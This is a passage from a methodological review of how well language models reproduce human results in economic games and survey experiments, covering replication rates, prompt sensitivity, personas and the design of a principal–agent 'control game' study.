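A model can therefore produce a larger standardized effect than people do because its groups differ more, because its answers vary less, or both.

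Finally, a model can match people's average and still answer quite unlike them. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of answers would have to move, on average, to turn into the other. For two sets of equal size, you sort each from lowest to highest, pair them off and average the gaps. Take the ten invented agents used earlier, three of whom freely give nothing while seven give 30. A model that transfers 21 points in all ten runs has the same mean, but its distance from them is

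(3 × 21 + 7 × 9) / 10 = 12.6 points.

### Written scenarios and survey experiments

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 experiments from 50 randomly selected articles in leading psychology and management journals. In all of them, participants read a short scenario and reported what they thought or would do. The latest version, from 2025, covers GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Cui and colleagues counted each reply as one participant, showed the model only one version of the scenario per reply, and collected as many replies as the original study had participants.

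The researchers reported main effects and interactions separately. A main effect is the average effect of one factor, such as control lowering transfers. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, as when control lowers transfers more if the minimum is low. An effect counted as reproduced if it was significant and had the same direction as in the human study.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
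|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 72.7% | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| Interactions reproduced | 45.7% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Main effects significant in the model but not in people | 67.8% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| Interactions significant in the model but not in people | 51.9% | 80.4% | 79.5% |

The percentages in the lower half are shares of the effects that were not significant in people. In an early version of the study, which used only GPT-4 and covered 154 experiments, the model reproduced 76% of main effects and 47% of interactions. Later papers such as *The AI interviewer* cite those figures.

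The models often produced significant effects where people had shown none, so their successful replications are less informative than they look. The published percentages imply that DeepSeek V3 produced a significant interaction, in either direction, in about 83% of the cases where people had shown one and 79.5% of the cases where they had not. A significant interaction in its answers is therefore almost no evidence that people would show one too. The figures are 92% and 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 67% and 52% for GPT-4. Each percentage is based on only a few dozen interactions, so the differences between models may be noise.

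Cui and colleagues offer the more favourable explanation that models do not get tired or distracted, so they may pick up real effects that noise hid in the human data. This can be at most part of the explanation, because less noise would narrow the spread of answers without widening the gap between groups. GPT-4's answers had a 45% smaller standard deviation than people's, but the differences between its group means were also 147% larger. For the other two models, those differences were more than three times as large as people's.

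GPT-4 also reproduced a smaller share of main effects involving race (41.5%) than of other main effects (76.8%), perhaps because its developers had trained it to avoid controversial answers. It did not do clearly worse on studies of power, status, compliance and social norms, which are closer to the control game.

GPT-4 looks better in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, a Stanford study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of invented Americans and compared the simulated answers across the experimental groups. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation stayed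 high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, which counts against the explanation that GPT-4 had already seen the results. An earlier working paper from the same project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects.

Even with a correlation that high, the predicted effect sizes can be far off. If a model predicted double every true effect, the correlation would still be 1. GPT-4 and human forecasters both overestimated effects by a factor of about two, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz. GPT-4's predictions were also less accurate for 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many interventions at once.

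In the experiments that Cui and colleagues repeated, the rank correlation between GPT-4's effect sizes and people's was 0.51 overall, 0.60 for psychology and 0.35 for management. They suggest the correlation was lower than for survey experiments because those mostly tested straightforward interventions, while top journals prefer surprising findings and complicated designs. The hidden cost of control is a surprising finding, since an agent who cares only about money would never give less because the principal set a minimum. So the lower correlations are probably the better guide to how well models would reproduce the control game.

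### Games and business decisions

In the control game, one participant's choice changes what another earns. Most of the scenarios and surveys lack this feature, and Cui and colleagues excluded experiments on team and group interaction.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) uses nine laboratory experiments on business decisions such as ordering stock, setting auction prices and choosing contracts. In one of them, a manufacturer with private information about demand sends a non-binding message to a supplier, who then decides how much capacity to build. Standard theory predicts that the supplier will ignore the message, but people partly trust it. The human findings are unusually solid because several laboratories had recently repeated all nine experiments with new subjects and confirmed the original results.

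The 11 models, which included GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, often reproduced the direction and significance of the human effects. However, the distribution of their answers frequently differed from that of human answers, even for the strong proprietary models. The spread was often wrong, and the models missed extreme choices and the separate clusters that appear when people follow different strategies.

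Zhang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap without retraining the models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the match in some experiments and worsened it in others. Adjusting the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words helped more consistently. But Cui and colleagues found that changing the main randomness setting hardly affected GPT-4's effect sizes, so a researcher may be able to make a model's answers more varied without making its reaction to a treatment more human. Tuning these settings also requires human data to compare against.

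How closely a model resembles people can depend on how the researcher obtains its answers. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025), three small open models played 121 two-player games that more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival had played in 2014. Both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They earned 10 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned S and the defector earned T. S ran from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, which gives 11 × 11 games. Some were prisoner's dilemmas, while in others cooperating earned more points whatever the other player did.

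When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for its choice directly, its cooperation looked almost random. They then asked for a long answer and had a second model extract the choice, led Llama through the reasoning in steps, and finally had the second model filter the answers by checking their logic. Each addition brought the pattern closer to the human one. With all three, Llama cooperated 40% of the time on average, compared with 48% for people, and its cooperation rate varied across games in much the same way as theirs.

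With the full procedure, Mistral-7B cooperated 72% of the time, mostly in games where T was no higher than 10. Qwen2.5-7B came close on the average, at 57%, but largely followed the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. So one of three models resembled people, and only after several refinements. A researcher could not have used the procedure to tell in advance which model to trust for a new game. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have since had the models play games outside the original range and registered the results as predictions. This is a fairer test because there are no human results for those games yet.

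The broadest recent test is HumanStudy-Bench, which Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. It covers 12 classic studies, including the original trust game, and scores models on 45 hypotheses that later human research supports. The researchers tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, each with four kinds of participant description, ranging from none to an invented life story.

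One of its two scores turns the human data into probabilities that an effect is positive, negative or absent, and does the same with the simulated data. The score is the probability that both fall into the same category:

score = (positive in people × positive in model) + (negative in people × negative in model) + (absent in people × absent in model)

If the human data make a positive effect 95% likely and no effect 5% likely, and the model's data put those probabilities at 10% and 90%, the score is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14. Answers that left all three possibilities equally likely would score one third. Repeating the experiments with new people would score about 0.85 on average, because some of the published results are not very decisive.

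The best combination of model and description, GPT-5 Nano with a life story, scored 0.59. Averaged over all models and descriptions, the scores were 0.53 in social psychology, 0.50 in individual judgment and 0.35 in strategic games (the trust game, bargaining, the prisoner's dilemma and related puzzles, and a number-guessing contest). The average for games is about what completely uninformative answers would score, but scores in the games varied widely. GPT-5 Nano reached 0.65 with a demographic description, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored above 0.32.

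Where people showed an effect in a definite direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect, and they were too large more often than too small. The benchmark's other score measures agreement in effect size, with 1 for a perfect match. The best combination scored 0.29, while a repeat with new people would score 0.97.

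These results are considerably worse than those of Cui and colleagues, even though the benchmark uses famous experiments that are probably described in the models' training data. The weak scores in strategic games account for some of the difference. The models also differ, as the benchmark used mostly small or inexpensive ones. Cui and colleagues also tested their prompts on GPT-4 first and rewrote them in the 35% of studies where it seemed to overlook the treatment. This may have improved their results, though the studies with unchanged prompts did at least as well as those with rewritten ones.

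### What to expect of the control game

None of these surveys includes the control game, so any forecast for it must be inferred from other experiments. Results from written scenarios suggest that a model has about a three-in-four chance of reproducing a significant drop in transfers under a low minimum. The benchmark's results suggest a chance of one half or less for a strategic game, and a forecast anywhere between those two figures is defensible.

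The control game's main result is also an interaction, because the harm from control depends on the size of the minimum, and Cui and colleagues found that models reproduced interactions less often than main effects. This interaction may be easier to reproduce than most, though. Suppose a model transfers 25 points when there is no minimum and exactly the minimum when there is one. Control would then lower its transfer by 20 points when the minimum is 5, by 15 when it is 10 and by 5 when it is 20. The harm shrinks as the minimum rises, as it did with people, but the model might just be treating the minimum as the amount the principal wants. Reproducing the pattern therefore wouldn't show that it has the same cause in models as in people.

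Individual differences are a more serious obstacle, because the principal's net result depends on the mix of selfish and generous agents. Among the ten invented agents, a minimum of 20 barely moved the mean transfer from 21, because the selfish agents' increases and the generous agents' cuts nearly cancelled out. A model that always transfers 21 when free has no selfish runs for the minimum to raise, and under control it can cut its transfer by only one point. Its mean would be between 20 and 21 however negatively it reacted to control. That is close to the human mean, but the model would have reproduced neither the selfish agents' increases nor the generous agents' larger cuts.

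Researchers can create variety by giving a model different instructions. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a GPT-3 model without such instructions always chose the division of money with the largest total. To match people's choices, the researchers had to use a mixture of agents, with 52% told to be selfish, 32% told to maximize the total and 15% told to care about equality. Such a mixture reproduces the range of human choices because it was fitted to human data, so its selfish and generous agents may not react to control as selfish and generous people do.

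Models also have difficulty imitating particular people. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which digital twins, models set up to answer as specific individuals, did not yet replicate those individuals' views. Training on individual answers may help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and their strongest model's predictions for new studies became 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. Control aversion is harder to capture than a single answer because it is the difference between two choices by the same agent. A model could match the distributions of free and controlled transfers but pair them wrongly, so that the runs that gave most when free were not the ones that cut back.

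Several repetitions of the control game found no net loss to the principal, so it is also unclear which human result a model should match. Liu, Shang and colleagues exclude hypotheses with mixed follow-up evidence from their scores, so their benchmark would probably leave out the net loss. If a model's average transfer did not fall when the principal imposed control, its result would differ from Falk and Kosfeld's but match those later experiments.

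Success rates from older models may not hold for newer ones, and it is hard to guess whether newer models would do better or worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 reproduced more effects than GPT-4 but exaggerated them more. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out models built to reason at length before answering. These models are now common, and some may give the selfish textbook answer, as o1-mini did in the trust game when told to maximize profit.

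## How much the answers depend on the wording of the prompt

A success rate describes how models answered one version of each prompt. The answers often change when the prompt does, which researchers usually call prompt sensitivity. The term covers three different things, only one of which makes a result an artefact.

### Rewording, framing and persona

A rewording keeps the rules, the payoffs and all other information in the prompt the same. For example, "you have 120 points" might become "your balance is 120 points". If a model in the agent's role then transfers 15 points less, the original transfer depended partly on the phrasing, because the rewording gave no new reason to transfer less.

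Social framing changes the described situation but not the payoffs, for example by calling the partner a friend or a business rival. Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, cite research in which people also chose differently when a game was presented as a Wall Street venture rather than a community endeavor. A model that treats friends better than rivals may therefore be doing what a person would do.

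Assigning the model a persona changes who is supposed to be deciding. Two people can reasonably transfer different amounts, and so can two personas, so it is a mistake to report one persona's choices as the model's general behavior.

Some changes to a prompt are hard to classify, such as Hagemann's switch between "constrain" and "force" in the control game's instructions. Both verbs describe the same rule, but "force" also suggests something about how the principal treats the agent, so a test of rewording alone has to avoid such words.

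### The same rules in different words

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested rewordings of the prompt in a game about a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left; otherwise, they all lose it with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

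Each group consisted of six copies of one model. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. The two rewordings kept all the rules and the hint. Other versions removed the hint, replaced the moral language with neutral terms, or used the neutral terms and also said that the player cared only about their own final payoff. The table shows the average contribution per player in games with a risk of 10% or 90%.

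| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 18.4 | 35.1 |
| Original, second run | 21.3 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 35.6 |
| First rewording | 21.3 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 31.8 |
| Second rewording | 20.9 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| No hint at equal shares | 21.7 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
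| Neutral language | 21.0 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 | 39.7 |
| Neutral language, selfish goal | 20.0 | 20.1 | 13.9 | 8.2 | 37.7 |

The rewordings changed four models' averages by at most one unit, but the second rewording lowered Grok's average from 35.1 to 20.6, from giving away nearly everything to giving an equal share. The second run of the original prompt reproduced Grok's high average, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing only the original prompt would have made Grok look unusually generous.

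The stability of the other four models is less reassuring because they contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk, even though a group earns more on average by contributing nothing when p is below one half. Haiku, Gemini and Qwen also contributed between 18 and 21 units when the risk was zero, where a contribution costs the player money and helps nobody. Neutral language barely reduced these zero-risk contributions, but adding the selfish goal cut Haiku's from 18.0 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4.

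A model that gives the same answer whatever the stakes will also give it under any rewording. In the control game, such a model might transfer the same amount with and without a minimum, and a researcher could mistake this for a lack of control aversion. Rewording the prompt is therefore informative only if the researcher also tests a change that should affect the answer, such as deducting more from the model's own points for each point it transfers.

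Qwen's average contribution nearly doubled when Huynh and colleagues removed the hint at equal shares from the prompt. This change took out information as well as altering the wording, but it shows how much a contribution that seems stable can depend on a couple of phrases.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. The models' behaviour in repeated two-player games held up across their robustness checks, and GPT-4 played differently when it received more information about its opponent.

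Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, found nearly the opposite. In their game, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The obvious request is 20, the best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on. People typically choose 17. They ran eight models 1,000 times each in early 2024, and the more advanced models, apart from GPT-3.5, mostly chose 19 or 20.

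Gao and colleagues then gave the models the same rules in English, Chinese, Spanish and German. GPT-4 chose numbers closer to 20 in Chinese than in English, while GPT-3.5 chose numbers in the middle of the range more often. They also changed the rules so that a player who asked for 20 won the bonus if the other player asked for 11. People choose 19 more often in this version, but GPT-4's answers stayed the same.

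Translating a prompt may change more than its wording, because Chinese text may lead a model to imitate Chinese speakers, who might play differently. That doesn't explain the result of another test, in which Gao and colleagues added encouragement to "take a deep breath" and work step by step. This moved the small model Llama 2 7B toward numbers that people rarely choose. Similar additions had very little effect on the largest models.

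How the model has to answer can also matter. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had four models make 25 decisions about dividing 100 points, either between two risky accounts or between themselves and another player. Each decision had its own exchange rates, which let the researchers score how consistently the choices served a single goal, from 0 to 1. The models scored between 0.95 and 1.00 when given the decisions one at a time, with the earlier ones still in view.

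The two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, became less consistent when all 25 decisions came in one prompt, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did not. Replacing free answers with a list of options also made the small models less consistent. In a second set of experiments, which included the dictator game and a public goods game, the list changed the answers of all four models in about half the games.

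These details affect any control game that uses the strategy method, because the researcher can ask for the free and the controlled transfer in one prompt or in two. They also complicate comparisons between published studies. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments on language models and found that four promised the model hypothetical payment throughout, six promised none, and two promised it only for some tasks. The experiments also used different randomness settings and answer formats. When two experiments get different results, these differences in setup may be the cause, rather than the models.

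### Friends, rivals and currency traders

Lorè and Heydari tested whether the payoffs or the social setting affected the models' choices more. They used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which each of two players cooperates or defects. Cooperating always earns more in one of these, the prisoner's delight, while the better choice in the other two depends on what the other player does. They placed every game in five settings: a summit between heads of state, a business meeting between chief executives, talks between industry leaders about environmental rules, a talk between teammates competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends. They ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

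GPT-4 mostly followed the payoffs, cooperating in two of the games and defecting in the other two, but in the chat between friends it cooperated whatever the payoffs were. GPT-3.5 tended to defect everywhere, even in the prisoner's delight, where defecting lowers its own earnings.

The researchers also calculated how much each game and each setting helped to predict a model's choices. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), the first version of the study, lists the individual scores. In this type of analysis, the scores add up to a measure of how well the game and the setting together predict the choices, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

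| Model | Average score of a game | Average score of a setting | Sum of all nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 | 0.056 | 0.046 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.158 | 0.049 | 0.88 |

Lorè and Heydari conclude that the social setting matters more than the game for GPT-3.5 and less than the game for GPT-4. The ratios support this, at about three to one in each case. But the two effects add up to so little for GPT-3.5 that neither the setting nor the game predicts much of its behavior. In absolute terms, the setting influenced GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5.

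Staff economists at the US Federal Reserve and a Stanford researcher studied a wider range of framings. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used a dictator game in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If Player B refuses, Player A keeps everything, so Player A has no financial reason to offer anything. The researchers asked the model to advise Player A, to play as a direct participant addressed as "you", or to take the role of Player A in a story about two players. These are the estimated offers when the prompt did not ask for reasons:

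| Model | Advises Player A | Plays as "you" | Plays as "Player A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 4 Scout's jump from 1% to about 45% is weaker evidence of instability than it looks, because an adviser has a good reason to recommend a low offer when the money belongs to the client. The gap between the last two columns is harder to justify. Mistral Small 3.1 faced the same decision in both but offered 16% in one and 44% in the other. Even these two prompts may differ in more than wording, because in the first-person prompt that Cook and colleagues print, the model shares the pot with the user instead of with a stranger.

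Most of the models offered close to half when they played. Cook and colleagues interpret this as a stronger dislike of inequality than people have, but the models' stated reasons suggest another explanation for some of these offers. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. It may have confused this game with the better-known ultimatum game, where that reason makes sense because a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In this game, a refusal would have made Player A richer.

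To remove the social context, the researchers disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to a buyer at a discount of p. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives (1 − p) × $100,000; otherwise, the trader sells at the market price for the full $100,000. In this version, both Llama 4 models offered no discount. Across the models, offers generally moved toward zero as the scenarios became more anonymous and abstract.

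The payoffs are identical to those of the dictator game, but players in that game divide a pot that neither of them has earned, while the trader would be giving away part of something she already owns for no reason. Many people would probably refuse too. The shift is an effect of framing, and showing that it is unlike human behaviour would require data on people's choices in the currency version.

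Cook and colleagues also shifted the offers without changing the prompt. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers a network computes between reading a prompt and replying, for pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words. In each pair, one prompt described the model as "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other as "a fair and equitable agent". They then added or subtracted multiples of the difference between the two sets of activations while the model played the plain dictator game. Adding the difference moved offers toward zero, and subtracting it moved them toward half. With extreme multiples, even Gemma 3 made more equal offers.

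The prompts that produced this difference all described the currency trade, yet it also worked in the dictator game, so it captures something more general than the text of one prompt. This result does not show what the model would do without any steering or framing, since every prompt describes the game in some way.

### Descriptions of people and instructions to be selfish

In the trust games of Ou and colleagues, switching the persona changed behaviour at least twice as much as switching the model. Cook and colleagues found much weaker effects in six of the seven models they tested. They gave each model 60 invented personas with an age, a job, a home town and a short character sketch, and collected about 25,000 dictator-game offers per model. The persona accounted for 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6% in any other model's.

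The difference is probably due to the content of the personas. Ou and colleagues told the model to play a selfish or an unselfish person, which is close to telling it how much to give. A description of a 54-year-old secretary from Georgia doesn't suggest an amount. Most models kept offering about half and changed only their explanations. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, justified an offer of 45% by citing professional fairness and balance. Gemma 3, however, offered nothing without a persona and more with one, and the amount depended partly on what the person had studied.

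Wang and colleagues also found that personas caused no significant change in how consistent the models' choices were in any of 112 comparisons, which covered 14 personas, four models and two types of decision. Personas did significantly change the models' preferences in games such as the dictator game. The two results are compatible, because a selfish person and a generous person can both choose consistently.

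In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma varied personas and experimental framings in the dictator game across several families of models. Ma concludes that giving a model a human identity does not produce human-like behaviour, and that the effects of model and prompt follow no clear pattern. A researcher therefore could not use one model's results to predict how a persona would change another model's transfers in the control game.

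### Larger reactions than people's

People also respond to framing, so how much a model responds matters as much as whether it responds. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep et al. (2026) adapted a decision task from human research and added nudges (defaults, suggestions or highlighted information), which steer a choice without removing any option. Models responded far more strongly than people, including to nudges that shifted people only slightly, and the effects were both good and bad. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them human data, did not reliably help. Some recent reasoning models came closer to human sensitivity, but they did so inconsistently and used a lot of computation.

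This resembles the exaggerated treatment effects in the repeated human experiments. It also makes a model in the control game more likely to take a minimum of 5 points as the amount the principal wants.

The choice of model can matter more than the prompt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. All the models performed similarly in games of coordination and competition. In cooperation games, such as prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

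These two rates are not strictly comparable. GPT-5 Nano played other language models as well as fixed programs, whereas Opus 4.6 played only fixed programs. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more often if its opponents do. The responses to an opponent's previous move avoid much of this problem, and they confirm that the models differ:

| Model | Cooperates after the other cooperated | Cooperates after the other defected |
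|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always stopped cooperating with a partner who defected, whereas GPT-4 usually did not in the one-shot game of Bauer and colleagues. Some of the difference could arise because the newer models played a repeated game, in which punishing a defection can benefit the punisher in later rounds. But the newer models can clearly react strongly to unkind treatment, as control aversion would require.

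Affonso randomized the labels and the order of the options, which controls for one source of artefacts. He had also planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the personality in the prompt, but did not do so on a large scale. Each of the nine frontier models played each combination of game and opponent only once. A gap of 70 percentage points would probably persist under most rewordings, but smaller gaps may not. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, Grok contributed 15 units more than Gemini under the original prompt but only 0.6 more under the second rewording.

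### What the prompt leaves unsaid

Gui and Toubia (2023) argued that changing one condition in a prompt, even by editing a single sentence, can also change what the model infers about the details the prompt leaves out. A prompt leaves out most of the situation, and the model's answer depends on those inferences.

For example, one version of a prompt might offer a worker a wage of 50 and another a wage of 200, with no other details about the job. The model may treat the higher-paid job as harder or more senior. If it then chooses more effort, the wage may not be the only cause. In a human experiment, random assignment prevents much of this problem because the subjects share a laboratory and the two groups have similar backgrounds.

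The problem can be written as a sum. Let f(t, u) be the model's answer when the stated condition is t and its unstated assumptions are u. The condition changes from 0 to 1, and the assumptions change with it from u₀ to u₁. The difference between the two answers is

f(1, u₁) − f(0, u₀) = [f(1, u₀) − f(0, u₀)] + [f(1, u₁) − f(1, u₀)].

The first bracket is the effect of the condition alone, which the researcher wants to measure. The second is the effect of the changed assumptions. More runs give a more precise estimate of the total but don't separate the two parts.

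The wording of the prompt probably affected GPT-4's behaviour toward friends in Lorè and Heydari's experiment. GPT-4's explanations for cooperating emphasized the long-term relationship, although the prompt explicitly described a game without one. The word "friend" apparently implied future meetings as well as affection, and cooperation for the sake of future meetings can be plain self-interest.

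In the control game, the experiment should measure some of the changed assumptions. If a model gives less because it takes the minimum as a sign of distrust, the researcher should count the result as control aversion. But it would be a confound if the model assumed that the controlled version takes place in a strict workplace, where people do only what the rules require.

Gui and Toubia suggest, according to Cook and colleagues, "unblinding" the model by telling it how the experimental conditions differ. This should keep the model's assumptions more alike across conditions. The control game already unblinds agents to some extent, because each one knows that the principal could have chosen otherwise. Assumptions are more likely to differ between a minimum set by the principal and one set by the rules, because a subject normally sees only one of these versions. Telling the model about both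 could stabilize its assumptions, but it could also reveal what the researcher hopes to find.

### How many wordings to use

Running one prompt thousands of times does not reduce the error that comes from its wording. Suppose a researcher writes W wordings and collects n answers to each. If the wordings are a random sample of all the reasonable ways to describe the game, the variance of the overall mean is

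(wording variance) / W + (sampling variance) / (W × n).

The wording variance measures how much the true averages of different wordings differ, and the sampling variance measures how much repeated answers to one wording differ. Take standard deviations of 6 points between wordings and 4 points between answers, which give variances of 36 and 16. The researcher can afford 1,000 answers:

| Design | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
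|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1,000 answers | 36 + 16/1,000 = 36.016 | 6.0 |
| 20 wordings, 50 answers each | 36/20 + 16/1,000 = 1.816 | 1.35 |

With one wording, the usual formula would include only the sampling variance and give a standard error of 4/√1,000, or about 0.13 points. The true uncertainty is almost 50 times as large. With 20 wordings, increasing the number of answers per wording from 50 to 5,000 would lower the standard error only from 1.35 to 1.34.

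Huynh and colleagues' results give a rough idea of realistic values. Across the original prompt and its two rewordings, Grok's averages have a standard deviation of about 7.6 units, compared with 0.7 or less for each of the other four models. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference suggests that the number of wordings a study needs depends heavily on the model.

A control experiment measures a difference between two conditions, so the researcher can reduce the error further by using each wording in both. A wording that makes the model more generous with and without a minimum then cancels out. What remains is the variation in the effect of control from one wording to another. If that has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the researcher collects 50 answers per wording in each condition, the variance of the estimated effect is

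2²/20 + 2 × 4²/(20 × 50) = 0.232,

which gives a standard error of about 0.5 points. Using 20 wordings for the free condition and 20 different ones for the controlled condition would give an error of about 1.9 points. That is a third of the 5.5-point drop that Falk and Kosfeld observed with a minimum of 10.

The formula understates the error if the wordings are too similar, for example if the researcher only swapped a few synonyms in one prompt. The variance in the sample is then smaller than the true variance across wordings. Averaging over wordings also doesn't remove an error that they all share, such as a hint at the same amount or an assumption implied by every version of the restriction.

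## Whether the behaviour comes from human-written data

If a model gave less when the principal controlled it, across 20 different wordings of the prompt, it would behave like many of the people in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. But the cause may have little to do with how people react to distrust.

### Four explanations

A model can produce a human-like result in at least four ways:

- Recall: the training data contained the published experiment or summaries of it, and the model repeats the finding.
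- Learned reciprocity: the model has read countless stories, arguments and negotiations in which people repay kindness and resent distrust, and it applies the pattern to a new case.
- Assistant character: post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, rewarded fair and helpful answers, so the model is generous whether or not people would be.
- Surface cues: a word, a number or an answer format in the prompt triggers the response, and the rest of the game hardly matters.

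These explanations predict different things when researchers change the test.

| Explanation | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Recall | Match published findings, and do worse on experiments that appeared after its training data ended |
| Learned reciprocity | Adjust to new payoffs and new partners roughly as people do, even before post-training |
| Assistant character | Be more generous after post-training than before it, including toward partners who treat it badly |
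| Surface cues | Change its answer when only the wording changes, and keep it when only the payoffs change |

In the original control game, for example, each point the agent gives up brings the principal two, so a transfer of 40 splits the points equally. If each point brought the principal three, the equal split would be a transfer of 30. A model that applies a general idea of fairness should then move its transfers toward 30, while one that recalls the published version should not change them.

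Recall and learned reciprocity both trace the behaviour to human writing, since journal articles are human writing too. All four explanations can be true at once. A model might learn from novels that people resent distrust, and post-training might make it less inclined to retaliate, but it might still retaliate when the prompt contains the word "force". Evidence for one is therefore seldom evidence against the others.

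### Language models as stand-ins for people

The best-known argument that models learn such behaviour from human-written text is in Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They call a language model *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the self-interested agent of economic theory, and argue that it is an implicit model of people. It learns about human behaviour explicitly, from social science publications, and implicitly, from text in which people bargain, complain about prices or explain a purchase. In response to economists' usual distrust of what people say about their choices, they argue that much of this text records actual decisions or the private reasoning behind them. They use simulated experiments to find promising hypotheses, but still want to confirm the results with human subjects.

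In one of their own experiments, they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model simple choices between two ways of dividing money, taken from Charness and Rabin's work. Without a persona prompt, the models chose quite differently from people. Llama tended to keep more for itself, while the other three tended to choose the largest combined payout. The original paper was almost certainly in the training data of all four, so training on a paper does not by itself make a model reproduce the paper's results.

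Horton and colleagues then told different copies of each model to care only about their own payoff, the total payoff or equality. They mixed these copies in the proportions that best matched human choices in the simple games, then used the mixture to predict human choices in more complicated two-stage games. The mean squared error was 0.094, about half the 0.182 for models without these instructions. This shows that a model can follow an instruction such as "You only care about your own payoff" in a new game. It is weaker evidence about what the models had learned from text, because the researchers took the proportions from human data. The two-stage games also came from the same published paper as the simple ones.

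Even if a model imitates people, it is unclear which people. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes three possibilities. The model could represent one typical person, each answer could be a random draw from the whole population, or the model could contain many characters from which the prompt selects one. Which of these is true affects the mix of selfish and generous agents in the control game. If the model represents one typical person, there is no mix, and if the prompt selects the character, the researcher's prompts determine the mix.

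The evidence is against treating a model's answers as random draws from the human population, which would be the most convenient case. In experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024) that Liang discusses, a model's answers varied far less than people's and usually clustered around a single value, whereas human answers had several peaks. Mei and colleagues also measured how probable a randomly chosen answer was under the distribution of human answers. By this measure the models looked more human than people, because their answers were on average more probable than those of actual people.

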